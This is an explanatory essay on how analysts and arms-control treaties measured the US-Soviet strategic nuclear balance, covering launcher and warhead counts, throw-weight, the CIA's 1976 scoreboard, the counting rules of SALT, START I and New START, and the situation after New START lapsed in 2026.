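# Rival Measures of the US–Soviet Nuclear Balance and of the US–China AI Balance

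## The two nuclear forces and the problem of comparing them

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each maintained a strategic nuclear force, meaning weapons that could reach the other's homeland. Both governments and many outside critics tried to work out which force was stronger, which required comparing unlike things. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more missiles and larger ones, while the United States had more warheads and greater accuracy, so who was ahead depended on what one counted. Comparisons of the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar difficulty, because the ranking depends on whether one measures computing capacity, the best models, skilled people or everyday use. The nuclear case has the longer record. The US government has declassified much of its secret analysis, and historians can check some of the American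 estimates against Soviet documents.

### What the forces consisted of

Each country had three ways of delivering a nuclear weapon over intercontinental distances. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were based on land, mostly in underground silos. Submarines carried submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) in tubes in their hulls. Heavy bombers carried bombs and, later, short-range missiles. American planners called the combination the triad and kept all three parts so that if one failed in a war, the others could still respond. Each silo, submarine tube and bomber counts as one strategic launcher, which official documents often call a "delivery vehicle".

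A warhead is one nuclear weapon with its own target, carried by a missile or a bomber. Until 1970 most missiles carried a single warhead. A few types carried a cluster of two or three that fell around the same spot, and analysts usually counted the cluster as one warhead because it could attack only one place. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) then allowed one missile to send several warheads to different targets. (A re-entry vehicle is the casing that protects a warhead as it re-enters the atmosphere.) The number of warheads a missile can carry depends partly on its throw-weight, which is the total weight its booster can send towards the target, including any decoys and the stage that releases the warheads.

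Yield is a weapon's explosive energy, measured in tons of TNT. A kiloton is a thousand tons and a megaton is a million. The distance the blast reaches grows much more slowly than the yield. According to a table of weapons effects in the State Department's *A Study of US-Soviet Military Relationships 1957-1976* (1967), a 50-kiloton weapon produces a pressure of 10 pounds per square inch (psi), enough to wreck an ordinary house, out to one mile. A one-megaton weapon releases twenty times the energy but produces the same pressure only out to 2.75 miles.

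Missile silos can withstand far more blast pressure than houses can, and the pressure a silo can survive is called its hardness. In the same State Department table, a one-megaton weapon produces 300 psi only within 0.4 miles of the explosion, so it has to explode within that distance to destroy a 300-psi silo. Analysts express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which they expect half the warheads to fall. If a missile's CEP is half a mile, more than half of its one-megaton warheads will land too far away to destroy that silo. The same error would hardly matter against a large city. A force that could easily destroy cities might therefore be poor at counterforce attacks, which target the other side's nuclear weapons.

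### When the measures agreed

The 1967 State Department study described how the favoured measure had changed within a decade. In 1957 people counted bombers, and in the early 1960s they counted missile launchers. By 1967 some analysts preferred total megatonnage or total warheads, because one launcher could now carry several warheads and large weapons did more damage than small ones. The study concluded that no single measure could represent the relationship between the two forces.

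For most of the 1960s this conclusion had few practical consequences, because the United States led on every simple measure of intercontinental strength. According to the State Department, by mid-1964 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles on land and at sea, while the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 ICBMs and about 100 SLBMs. In 1967 the United States still had more ICBMs, more than three times as many long-range bombers, four times as many warheads and over 50 percent more megatonnage. The Soviet Union was ahead in medium-range missiles, but those threatened Western Europe and could not reach the United States. During the test-ban treaty hearings, as Time's *Defense* reported, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told Congress that the United States would maintain or even increase its superiority.

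In the best-known dispute of the period, over a supposed "missile gap", those involved accepted missile counts as the measure but disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In June 1961 the official estimate was 10 to 15 Soviet ICBMs. The Air Force put Soviet ballistic missiles at 120 or more, and the State Department thought 200 possible. American analysts later concluded that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs at the time, when the United States had 28 ICBMs and 80 submarine missiles. McNamara recalled, in an interview published as WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, that it took three or four weeks in office to find that there was a gap and that the United States was ahead. Better intelligence could settle a dispute about numbers, but it could do less to settle the disputes of the 1970s, when launcher counts were fairly secure and people disagreed about what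 they meant.

The State Department officials correctly expected that by 1976 the Soviet Union would lead by some criteria, such as megatonnage, and the United States by others, such as number of warheads. They also warned that "box score" comparisons would invite manipulation by domestic critics and by Moscow.

### How the forces grew apart

The United States reached 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine tubes in 1967 and stopped there. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that September, McNamara explained why he thought this was enough. The weapons on alert alone numbered more than 2,200 and averaged over a megaton each, and 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. By that reasoning, a few hundred more launchers would have added very little.

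American designers had also moved towards smaller missiles. *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976), a secret CIA report, notes that the early ICBMs on both sides were large, and that the Titan II, which the United States deployed in 1963, could deliver roughly twice the yield of any Soviet ICBM until 1966. For the bulk of its force, however, the United States chose the Minuteman, a solid-fuel missile that was smaller, cheaper, more accurate and quick to launch. From 1970 it improved the force without enlarging it. The Minuteman III carried three warheads of 170 kilotons each, and the Poseidon submarine missile, on patrol from March 1971, carried about ten smaller ones. The bomber fleet shrank as older aircraft retired but stayed more than twice the size of the Soviet fleet, and from 1973 a new short-range missile allowed the B-52s to carry more weapons.

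The Soviet Union spent the same years building launchers. Its ICBM force grew from 225 at the end of 1965 to 1,587 at the end of 1973. The most numerous type, the liquid-fuelled SS-11, was comparable to the first Minuteman in yield and throw-weight but substantially less accurate than the Minuteman II, which entered service in the same year. The Soviet Union also deployed the much larger SS-9. Soviet archival figures published in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) show that most SS-9s carried a single 20-megaton warhead, with more than a hundred times the yield of one Minuteman III warhead. The CIA admitted it did not know why Moscow wanted such a missile. It might have been a remedy for poor accuracy, an answer to the Titan II, or a way to attack American silos.

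In the 1970s Soviet growth shifted to submarines, which were entering service at about six a year. The first Soviet MIRVed missiles appeared in 1974, four years after the American ones, in three types: the SS-17 with four warheads, the SS-19 with six and the SS-18 with eight. Podvig found that the Soviet Union built all three in large part to satisfy the rival design bureaus and to keep down the cost of converting silos. The number of Soviet bombers hardly changed.

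The standard public count comes from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that tracked nuclear arsenals. Its *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946–1989* (Norris and Cochran, 1990) compiles year-end figures for both sides.

| End of year | Country | ICBMs | SLBMs | Bombers | All launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | United States | 854 | 384 | 650 | 1,888 | 4,703 |
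| 1965 | Soviet Union | 225 | 75 | 163 | 463 | 829 |
| 1970 | United States | 1,054 | 656 | 390 | 2,100 | 5,239 |
| 1970 | Soviet Union | 1,361 | 317 | 157 | 1,835 | 2,216 |
| 1976 | United States | 1,054 | 656 | 382 | 2,092 | 10,682 |
| 1976 | Soviet Union | 1,539 | 849 | 157 | 2,545 | 3,477 |

The Soviet launcher totals here are sums of the three preceding columns, because the totals Norris and Cochran printed for those years do not match their own entries.

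Between 1970 and 1976 the number of American launchers barely changed while the number of American warheads doubled. The two countries also divided their warheads differently among ICBMs, submarines and bombers. In 1976 they had nearly the same number on ICBMs, 2,144 American and 2,099 Soviet, but these made up 20 percent of the American total and 60 percent of the Soviet total. The American lead came from submarines, with 4,688 warheads against 810, and from bombers, with 3,850 against 568.

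The launcher columns are more reliable than the warhead column. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945–1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) revised the pair's earlier Soviet warhead totals upward, to 885 for 1965, 2,327 for 1970 and 4,005 for 1976. The Pentagon's published figures for mid-1976 were about 8,900 American warheads and 3,500 Soviet. Bombers account for much of the difference on the American side, since a bomber has no fixed load and, in Norris and Cochran's view, the Pentagon understated bomber weapons to avoid revealing its war plans. The United States was ahead despite these differences, by about two and a half to one in the Pentagon's figures and about three to one in the 1990 figures.

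### The CIA's scoreboard

The Nixon administration had accepted the idea of nuclear parity several years before the CIA issued its report in November 1976. The agency's analysts reviewed the common measures of offensive forces, leaving out civil defence, air defence and anti-submarine warfare, and found that the measures did not all favour the same side.

| Measure | What the CIA added up | Leader in 1976 |
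|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | ICBM launchers, submarine tubes and bombers | Soviet Union |
| Equivalent megatonnage | Yields, adjusted because the area destroyed grows more slowly than the energy released | Soviet Union |
| Missile throw-weight | Weight that all missiles could send towards their targets | Soviet Union |
| Lethal area for soft targets | Area that the force could expose to 15 psi or more | Soviet Union |
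| Missile warheads | Independently targetable warheads on ICBMs and SLBMs | United States |
| Total weapons | Missile warheads plus bomber weapons | United States |
| Missile K factor | An index of yield and accuracy against hardened targets | United States |
| Counterforce index | Silos of 1,000 psi that ICBMs could expect to destroy | United States |
| Throw-weight plus bomber payload | Missile throw-weight and the weight of bombers' weapons | Rough balance |

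Counting how many rows each country leads would be misleading, because several rows measure the same advantage. Equivalent megatonnage, throw-weight and lethal area all rise when a country builds bigger missiles, so the Soviet preference for large ICBMs is counted three times. American accuracy is likewise counted in both the K factor and the counterforce index. The result can also depend heavily on definitions, as the last row shows. The Soviet Union had held a wide lead in missile throw-weight since the late 1960s, but the lead disappeared once the CIA added what the bombers carried. The analysts declined to name an overall winner, writing that since the early 1970s it had become "increasingly difficult to determine which country holds a strategic advantage".

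The CIA could also measure some rows more reliably than others. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but accuracy was harder to determine. In 1974, American intelligence agencies generally agreed that the first Soviet MIRVed missiles had a CEP of about 470 metres at best, whereas the archival figures that Podvig published range from 650 to 700 metres. Because the K factor varies with the inverse square of the CEP, crediting a missile with 470 metres when it achieves 700 more than doubles its score. If the CIA's graphs rested on that consensus, the true American lead in K factor was wider than the agency thought. The Soviet leads in launchers and throw-weight do not depend on accuracy.

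### Static, quasi-dynamic and dynamic measures

The CIA sorted its measures by how much of an attack each one is meant to represent. A static measure adds up one property of the weapons across a whole force, without regard to targets. Launchers, warheads, throw-weight and megatonnage are static measures, and the CIA grouped the K factor with them although it combines two properties. Static measures are simple, and people who disagree about strategy can usually agree on the arithmetic, but the results show little about what the force could accomplish.

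A quasi-dynamic measure adds an artificial target with a single standard hardness. To find lethal area, the analyst calculates the area that one weapon of each type would expose to 15 psi, multiplies it by the number of those weapons, and adds up the results. By this method, each side could devastate more than 29,000 square nautical miles of the other's territory. The total overstates the real capability because it ignores the overlap between neighbouring explosions and the irregular shape of cities. It also includes weapons intended for silos.

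The counterforce index applies the same approach to a silo hardened to 1,000 psi. The analyst calculates each weapon's chance of destroying the silo and counts only those types that have at least an even chance with one or two shots. Suppose a force has 100 warheads, each with a 30 percent chance. Two aimed at one silo have a 51 percent chance of destroying it (1 − 0.7²), so the force has fifty pairs and scores about 25 silos. If each warhead had a 25 percent chance, a pair would reach only 44 percent and the force would score zero. The cut-off is a defensible guide to what a planner would attempt, but it means that a small improvement in accuracy can take a whole class of missile from zero to a respectable score. A sharp rise in the index's trend line may therefore reflect only a small technical change. The CIA also warned that most Soviet silos of the period and some American ones were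 probably softer than 1,000 psi.

Dynamic measures simulate the use of the weapons. The analyst specifies who strikes first, which targets each side chooses and how hard those targets are, and then calculates a result, such as the number of silos left standing or people killed. These measures come closest to what governments wanted to know. In 1967 the State Department officials called the destruction a force could inflict or prevent the most meaningful measure, but added that calculating it required so many assumptions that experts could rarely agree on the results. The standard for judging the results also changed. In 1961–62 American officials defined the minimum needed for deterrence as the death of 40 percent of the Soviet population, and by 1967 they had lowered it to 20 percent.

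For similar reasons, the CIA described two dynamic measures, surviving silos and damage to population and industry, but presented no calculations of either. Estimates of silo hardness, targeting plans and knowledge of weapons effects had changed so much since 1965 that the analysts could not devise one method for the whole period. They had only recently taken account of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or disables another arriving nearby. They also thought such calculations were of little use for predicting the outcome of a war, because the models left out operational matters such as the timing of an attack. Research on models of what would survive a first strike was still under way.

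### Total forces and forces on line

Any comparison of the two forces depends on which weapons are counted. For delivery vehicles, the CIA counted the total force, including launchers under conversion and submarines in the shipyard for overhaul. For every other measure, it counted only the force on line, which excluded those launchers and submarines, because it judged that a submarine taken apart for overhaul has no military potential. Norris and Cochran count the total force throughout their table, which is one reason their warhead figures may differ from the CIA's.

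A stricter count would include only weapons ready to fire, and the two countries differed greatly in readiness. American planners feared a surprise attack, so they kept about half their missile submarines at sea and many of their bombers on alert. Soviet planners, the CIA believed, expected to have warning of a war. They kept no more than 15 percent of their missile submarines on patrol and did not disperse their bombers. The 1976 totals would then put roughly 330 American submarine missiles at sea and fewer than 130 Soviet ones, although the Soviet Union had more launch tubes.

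Establishing how many missiles were ready to fire is much harder than establishing how many existed. The CIA believed in 1976 that the Soviet Union kept only a small fraction of its ICBMs at full readiness. Two decades later, Norris and Cochran wrote that more than 80 percent of Soviet ICBMs were on alert during the Cold War, able to launch within minutes. The two statements may use different definitions of readiness, or Soviet practice may have changed after 1976. Either way, an analyst who tried to count only the weapons ready to fire in 1976 could have been wrong by a thousand Soviet missiles.

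## Counting launchers and counting warheads

American and Soviet negotiators began by counting launchers because each government could check the other's launchers for itself. A satellite can photograph a silo or a submarine in harbour, but not a spare missile stored in a shed. According to *Measures and Trends U.S. and U.S.S.R. Strategic Force Effectiveness* (1978), a Santa Fe Corporation report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, spare missiles would matter little at the start of a war, when each launcher could fire only one missile. Firing a missile damages most silos too badly for a quick reload. Some analysts thought the Soviet SS-17 and SS-18 left the silo before their engines lit, which would prevent this damage, but even then the crew would need considerable time to load another missile. A submarine would have to return to port or meet a supply ship in a protected anchorage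 to reload.

Analysts count silos and bombers directly, and for submarines they multiply the number of boats of each type by the tubes each boat carries. For example, 41 American submarines with 16 tubes each make 656 launchers. The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), allowed up to 1,710 missile launchers for the United States and 2,359 for the Soviet Union. The United States could accept this gap because it led in bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave these ceilings to the Senate in March 1973, in testimony reprinted in NATO's *Published Material Related to Nuclear Defence* (1973).

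The next treaty, SALT II of 1979, contained rules to keep the count meaningful (*United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, American Presidency Project). Each side promised not to keep surplus ICBMs at launch sites or develop systems for rapid reloading. Each also agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites or build shelters that hid its own silos from them.

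### What a launcher count ignores

A B-52 bomber counts as one launcher whether it carries 20 short-range missiles or four bombs. A silo holding a Minuteman III with three warheads and a submarine tube holding a Poseidon with ten also count as one launcher each.

Each launch tube also counts as one, regardless of the quality of its missile. In the late 1970s, the SS-N-8 missile on Soviet Delta-class submarines could fly about 4,200 nautical miles. The SS-N-4, which first armed the old diesel-powered Golf class, had a range of about 310 nautical miles, so the submarine had to come close to the American coast before it could fire. Survivability doesn't affect the count either, so a missile hidden at sea adds the same amount to the total as one in a silo that the enemy has mapped.

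The measure also counts launchers under repair or conversion, so the Santa Fe Corporation analysts thought it overstated the number of missiles available for a first launch. Moorer tried to correct for this by leaving submarines in overhaul out of his chart, and the Soviet Union was still ahead.

According to the Santa Fe analysts, the Soviet Union passed the United States in ICBM launchers in 1969, in all launchers in 1972 and in submarine tubes in 1973. But they wrote that an advantage of 1.3 to 1 would not be very significant if one side had 1,300 launchers and the other 1,000. In Norris and Cochran's figures, the overall Soviet lead was about 1.2 to 1 at the end of 1976.

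### Which weapons belonged in the count

Aircraft caused many more arguments about definition than silos did, because an aircraft's reach depends on where it takes off and whether it can refuel on the way.

The hardest case was the Backfire, a supersonic Soviet bomber of the 1970s. In 1973 Moorer thought it best suited to targets around the edge of the Soviet Union, unless the Soviet Union had enough tankers to refuel it in flight. The bomber could probably be refueled that way, and the Soviet Union had a few tankers and at least two new jet transports that could be converted. By 1978 the Pentagon judged that the Backfire could reach the United States, while Soviet officials insisted that it was a medium bomber for nearby targets. The Santa Fe analysts drew two lines on their bomber graph, one with the Backfire and one without.

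President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 to count heavy bombers but did not define the term. The SALT II negotiators eventually dealt with the Soviet Backfire bomber outside the treaty. In June 1979 Brezhnev handed President Jimmy Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft intercontinental range, by refuelling or any other means, and would not raise its production rate. He confirmed that this rate would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States regarded these commitments as essential to the treaty.

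The Backfire therefore added nothing to the Soviet total. The treaty was to run until the end of 1985, long enough for the Soviet Union to build almost 200 more Backfires at the permitted rate. The Soviet Union declared only 156 heavy bombers, so if the Pentagon's assessment was right, Backfires could have come to outnumber the bombers the treaty counted.

The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about American forward-based systems, which were nuclear-armed aircraft stationed close to its territory. American fighter-bombers in Europe could strike the western Soviet Union, and the US Navy had nuclear-capable aircraft on its carriers. Soviet negotiators proposed including these systems, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, but the agreed totals left them out. SALT II defined an ICBM as a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres,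 the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. This definition suited the United States, which had allies and bases near Soviet territory. It also left out the Soviet medium-range missiles that could hit those allies.

Each government argued that a weapon able to hit its homeland was strategic, and applied the argument mainly to the other's aircraft. The American counterpart to the Backfire was the FB-111, a smaller bomber that could fly between continents with refuelling. The treaty listed only the B-52 and the B-1 as current American heavy bombers.

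A smaller question was whether to count the launchers on older submarines. The Interim Agreement did not cover about 60 missile launchers on Soviet diesel-powered submarines. After mid-1972 Moorer's staff moved them from the strategic column to "theater nuclear forces", although the submarines had not changed. The Santa Fe analysts kept the Golf class in their own count until 1977. SALT II counted every ballistic-missile tube on a nuclear-powered submarine, but it counted a tube on a diesel submarine only if the tube held a modern missile, which mostly meant one first tested since 1965.

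The two sides also disagreed about when to start counting a submarine under construction. In 1972 American intelligence counted 42 modern Soviet missile submarines, 30 already in the water and 12 in the assembly buildings. Soviet officials claimed 48, because workers were making major sections of other boats elsewhere. Even if each of the 12 unfinished boats had 16 missile tubes, the American estimate would give a total of only 668 tubes. The Interim Agreement's starting figure for modern Soviet submarines was 710 tubes, which fits the Soviet claim.

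Bombers in storage could change a total just as much. Under SALT II, which covered weapons in reserve or "mothballed", the United States declared 573 heavy bombers in June 1979. Norris and Cochran counted 382 American bombers at the end of 1976. Most of the difference is probably retired B-52s in storage, which would have been of little use in a sudden war.

### How MIRVs separated launchers from targets

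When each missile carried one warhead, the number of missile launchers was also the maximum number of targets the missile force could attack. MIRVs allowed a single missile to attack several targets. After the booster burns out, a small manoeuvring stage called a bus flies on and releases the warheads on a preset programme.

Suppose two countries are equal by launcher count, with 1,000 missile launchers each. The first has only single-warhead missiles and can attack 1,000 targets. The second has 500 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each and 500 Poseidons with ten each. It has 1,500 warheads on land and 5,000 at sea, so it can attack 6,500 targets.

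If the first country builds 500 more single-warhead missiles, it takes a three-to-two lead in launchers but still has fewer than a quarter as many warheads as the second. If the second country then replaces 100 Minuteman IIIs with 100 more Poseidon tubes, it gains 700 warheads without changing its launcher total.

The actual American force had a similar structure. In June 1979 the United States declared 1,710 missile launchers, including 550 for MIRVed ICBMs and 496 for MIRVed submarine missiles. With three warheads on each of those ICBMs and ten on each of those submarine missiles, the 1,046 missiles carried 6,610 warheads. Adding one warhead for each of the other 664 missiles gives 7,274, more than four per launcher.

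MIRVs also reduced the number of missiles needed to attack silos. A country with single-warhead missiles had to use at least one missile for every silo it tried to destroy. With three warheads on each missile, 334 missiles were enough to aim one warhead at each of 1,000 silos. A country with as many launchers as its rival could still fear that the rival might disarm it using only a fraction of the rival's force.

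### Counting warheads instead

A warhead count reflects the number of targets a force can attack better than a launcher count does. The analyst multiplies the number of missiles of each type by the warheads each one carries, then adds the bombers' weapons. Each Polaris A-3 missile still counts as one warhead because its three warheads fall around a single point.

Counting warheads favoured the United States throughout the 1970s. Moorer told the Senate in 1973 that warheads were the only measure of offensive strength in which the United States was likely to keep its lead for the next five years. He warned that the Soviet Union could narrow the gap if it fitted MIRVs quickly, since its missiles were large enough to carry many warheads.

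Warheads were harder to count than launchers because nobody could see them from above. American analysts had to estimate how many Soviet missiles carried MIRVs and how many warheads each one carried.

Bomber weapons were even harder to count. The Santa Fe analysts assumed maximum loads and acknowledged that their results were upper limits and probably overstated. One B-52 load was four bombs and 20 short-range missiles, or 24 weapons. Multiplying that by Norris and Cochran's 382 American bombers for 1976 gives 9,168 weapons, although some of those aircraft could not have carried so many. Norris and Cochran counted 3,850 bomber weapons that year. Choosing a maximum load over a realistic one could therefore have changed the American total by several thousand weapons, more than the whole Soviet arsenal in their table.

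Even a correct total counts unlike weapons as equal. A bomb that takes many hours to arrive adds as much to the total as an ICBM warhead that takes half an hour. The warheads on one missile also have to land within a limited area, known as its footprint, so ten warheads on one missile allow a narrower choice of targets than ten separate missiles.

### Equal launcher totals: Vladivostok and SALT II

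At Vladivostok, Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 launchers, including heavy bombers, and to 1,320 MIRVed systems. The second limit applied to the missiles that carried MIRV warheads, although the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* describes it as a cap on the warheads themselves. In 1979 the United States was within the limit with 1,046 such missiles, which carried more than 6,000 warheads.

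Negotiators then had to find a way to recognise a MIRVed missile from outside its silo. An American paper of November 1975, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), still listed MIRV verification among the unresolved issues. SALT II solved the problem by counting every missile of a type as MIRVed if either side had tested that type with MIRVs, whatever the individual missile carried. It applied the same rule to launchers, and also counted every ICBM launcher in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed.

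The type rule could overstate the Soviet force. The Soviet Union had also tested all four of its MIRVed missile types with a single warhead, and any single-warhead versions it deployed still counted toward the limit on MIRVed missiles.

SALT II kept the Vladivostok numbers and added tighter limits within them. The table compares these limits with what the two governments declared when they signed. The overall totals are sums of the declared categories.

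| What counted | Limit | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, submarine tubes and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 from January 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missiles plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The overall limit was harder on the Soviet Union, which would have had to remove 104 launchers at once and another 150 in 1981. The United States could have added 117 launchers under the first limit. To meet the second, it would have had to remove only 33 of its existing launchers, which it could have done by scrapping stored bombers.

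None of the MIRV limits required either side to cut anything, and the Soviet Union had far more room to grow. Between November 1978 and June 1979, it added 48 MIRVed missiles while its launcher total stayed at 2,504.

The limit of 820 on MIRVed ICBMs mattered most to the Soviet Union, which kept most of its MIRVs on land, but still allowed a very large force. The treaty allowed ten warheads on each SS-18 and six on each SS-19. In early 1988 Air & Space Forces Magazine put the SS-18 force at 308 missiles. If the Soviet Union had used the other 512 places for SS-19s, its MIRVed ICBMs could have carried 6,152 warheads. The 550 American Minuteman IIIs carried 1,650.

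The United States gained from how bombers were counted. The gap between the limits of 1,320 and 1,200 left room for 120 bombers with long-range cruise missiles before each additional one displaced a MIRVed missile. Existing bomber types could carry up to 20 cruise missiles each, so 120 bombers could carry 2,400 weapons but count as 120.

SALT II limited the number of warheads on each type of missile, generally to the most it had carried in a test, which was often more than it carried in service. The Minuteman III had been tested with seven warheads and the Poseidon with 14. At those numbers, the 1,046 American MIRVed missiles would have carried 10,794 warheads instead of 6,610. Under the treaty, the United States also agreed to put no more than three warheads on each Minuteman III, but the limit for the Poseidon remained 14.

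Neither country ratified SALT II, though both observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### START I: a fixed number for each type

In the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) of the 1980s, the two governments agreed to limit warheads directly but soon disagreed about which ones. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States wanted a cap of 3,300 on ICBM warheads, and Soviet officials said they would accept it if the United States accepted the same cap on submarine warheads. Each proposal would have limited the other side's main force. Fixed ICBMs made up roughly 65 percent of Soviet strategic striking power and about 20 percent of American striking power.

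The treaty of July 1991, published in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, contained neither cap. It allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 of the warheads on missiles. Other limits constrained the Soviet force more than the American one. For example, the treaty limited warheads on heavy ICBMs, in practice the Soviet SS-18, to 1,540, and it also limited missile throw-weight.

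The 6,000 were "attributed" warheads. The treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many. For a new type, the number was generally the most re-entry vehicles it had carried in a test. The treaty also set a minimum for some new types, to stop a country from testing a large missile with one warhead and adding more later. The minimum was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. If a missile could throw 2,500 kilograms and had flown with a 150-kilogram re-entry vehicle, 40 percent of its throw-weight would be 1,000 kilograms. Dividing that by 150 gives 6.7, so the missile would count as at least six warheads even if it carried one.

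For missiles, the attributed total was an upper limit on the real one. Neither side was allowed to load more warheads than the attributed number, and inspectors had the right to check. A government could lower the number for some types by removing warheads, up to a total of 1,250 across its force. For the Minuteman III, and for any other type that lost more than two warheads per missile, it also had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and install a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back.

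For bombers, the real number could be much higher than the attributed one. The first 150 American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each but could carry up to 20. The first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each and could carry up to 16. The United States could therefore have 3,000 cruise missiles that counted as 1,500, and the Soviet Union 2,880 that counted as 1,440. An American force at the 6,000 limit, with all 150 of these bombers fully loaded, would have had at least 7,500 warheads.

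The discount was greater for bombers without long-range cruise missiles. Each counted as one warhead, even though a B-52 with bombs and short-range missiles could carry 24 weapons. The usual justification was that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack, because they take hours to arrive and have to get past air defences. That is a reasonable argument about stability, but the rule also favoured the country that relied more on bombers. In 1988 the United States planned a force of 231 B-1 and B-2 bombers, which would have counted as 231 warheads if they carried no long-range cruise missiles.

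### New START: warheads on missiles, and one for each bomber

START I expired in December 2009. Its successor with Russia, New START, changed the unit again. The text is in *New START Treaty*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. Each side could have up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. For missiles, the treaty replaced attribution with the actual number of re-entry vehicles on each missile, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Inspectors could visit bases to check the count.

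Every deployed nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, even if it was armed with cruise missiles. Sixty bombers would count as 60 warheads, although they could carry 1,200 at START I's maximum of 20 cruise missiles each. By this time both countries kept several dozen nuclear bombers, so the undercount no longer favoured the United States as strongly.

The table applies each set of rules to two imaginary forces that have 2,300 weapons each. Force A has 100 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each, 100 Poseidons with ten warheads each and 50 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each. Force B has 230 ICBMs with ten warheads each. The START I row assumes that each missile carries as many warheads as the treaty attributes to it.

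| Rule | Unit | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | Missile launchers | 200 | 230 |
| SALT II | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 250 | 230 |
| START I | Attributed warheads | 1,800 | 2,300 |
| New START | Warheads on missiles, plus one for each bomber | 1,350 | 2,300 |
| Actual weapons | Warheads and cruise missiles | 2,300 | 2,300 |

Force A has 450 fewer warheads under New START's counting rules than under START I's, even though its weapons are the same. Comparing the two treaties' limits is therefore misleading. A State Department fact sheet, *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty*, described the new warhead limit as 74 percent lower than START I's. The arithmetic is correct, but the two treaties count warheads differently.

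The fact sheet also put the limit 30 percent below that of the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which required each side to reduce its arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads. The New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* argued that this figure also overstated the reduction. A country already at 1,700 would have to remove only 150 warheads, less than nine percent, and under the bomber rule it might not have to remove even that many. The criticism is sound as an account of the limits, but it does not establish how many weapons either country withdrew.

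Counting the warheads actually loaded on missiles also had a weakness, because a missile could carry fewer than it had room for. A Minuteman III with one warhead counted as one, although the type had carried three for decades. The count was accurate on the day of an inspection, but it left out stored warheads that crews could load later. This favored whichever country had more empty places on its missiles and more stored warheads to fill them.

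### Since February 2026

New START had a ten-year term, which could be extended once by up to five years, and it ended in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, noted that this left the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on strategic offensive weapons for the first time in decades. They mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor.

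Russia had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. Washington declined and said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published when the six months ran out. The talks had still not begun at the end of September, and a Kremlin spokesman quoted in DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) expected them to take a long time once they did. In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026, for the Russian state outlet Sputnik), but their declaration did not replace the expired limits.

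None of the counting rules now binds either country, and neither has a treaty right to inspect the other's missiles. Each can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but the changes that now worry Russian officials would barely show in such a count. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative at the United Nations in Geneva, said that the United States had confirmed it was ready to return stored warheads to its missiles and to re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for Russian state television. Gatilov was making a case against Washington, but he acknowledged that it was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads. If the United States did return the stored warheads, the number on its missiles could rise by hundreds while the number of launchers stayed the same.

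## Throw-weight: how much a missile can carry

A warhead count covers only the weapons a missile carries now. In the 1970s some American officials worried more about what Soviet missiles could carry later, which they judged by throw-weight. The United States had more warheads, but the Soviet Union had bigger missiles, which could carry many more warheads once Soviet designers learned to make warheads small.

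The SALT II negotiators defined an ICBM's throw-weight as the combined weight of its re-entry vehicles, the bus or other device that aims and releases them, and its decoys and other aids for getting past defences. The definition, printed with the treaty in *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), leaves out the booster and its fuel. Because a bus has its own engines, booster and payload can be hard to distinguish, so the negotiators also excluded certain release and aiming devices if they could add more than 1,000 metres per second to a warhead's speed.

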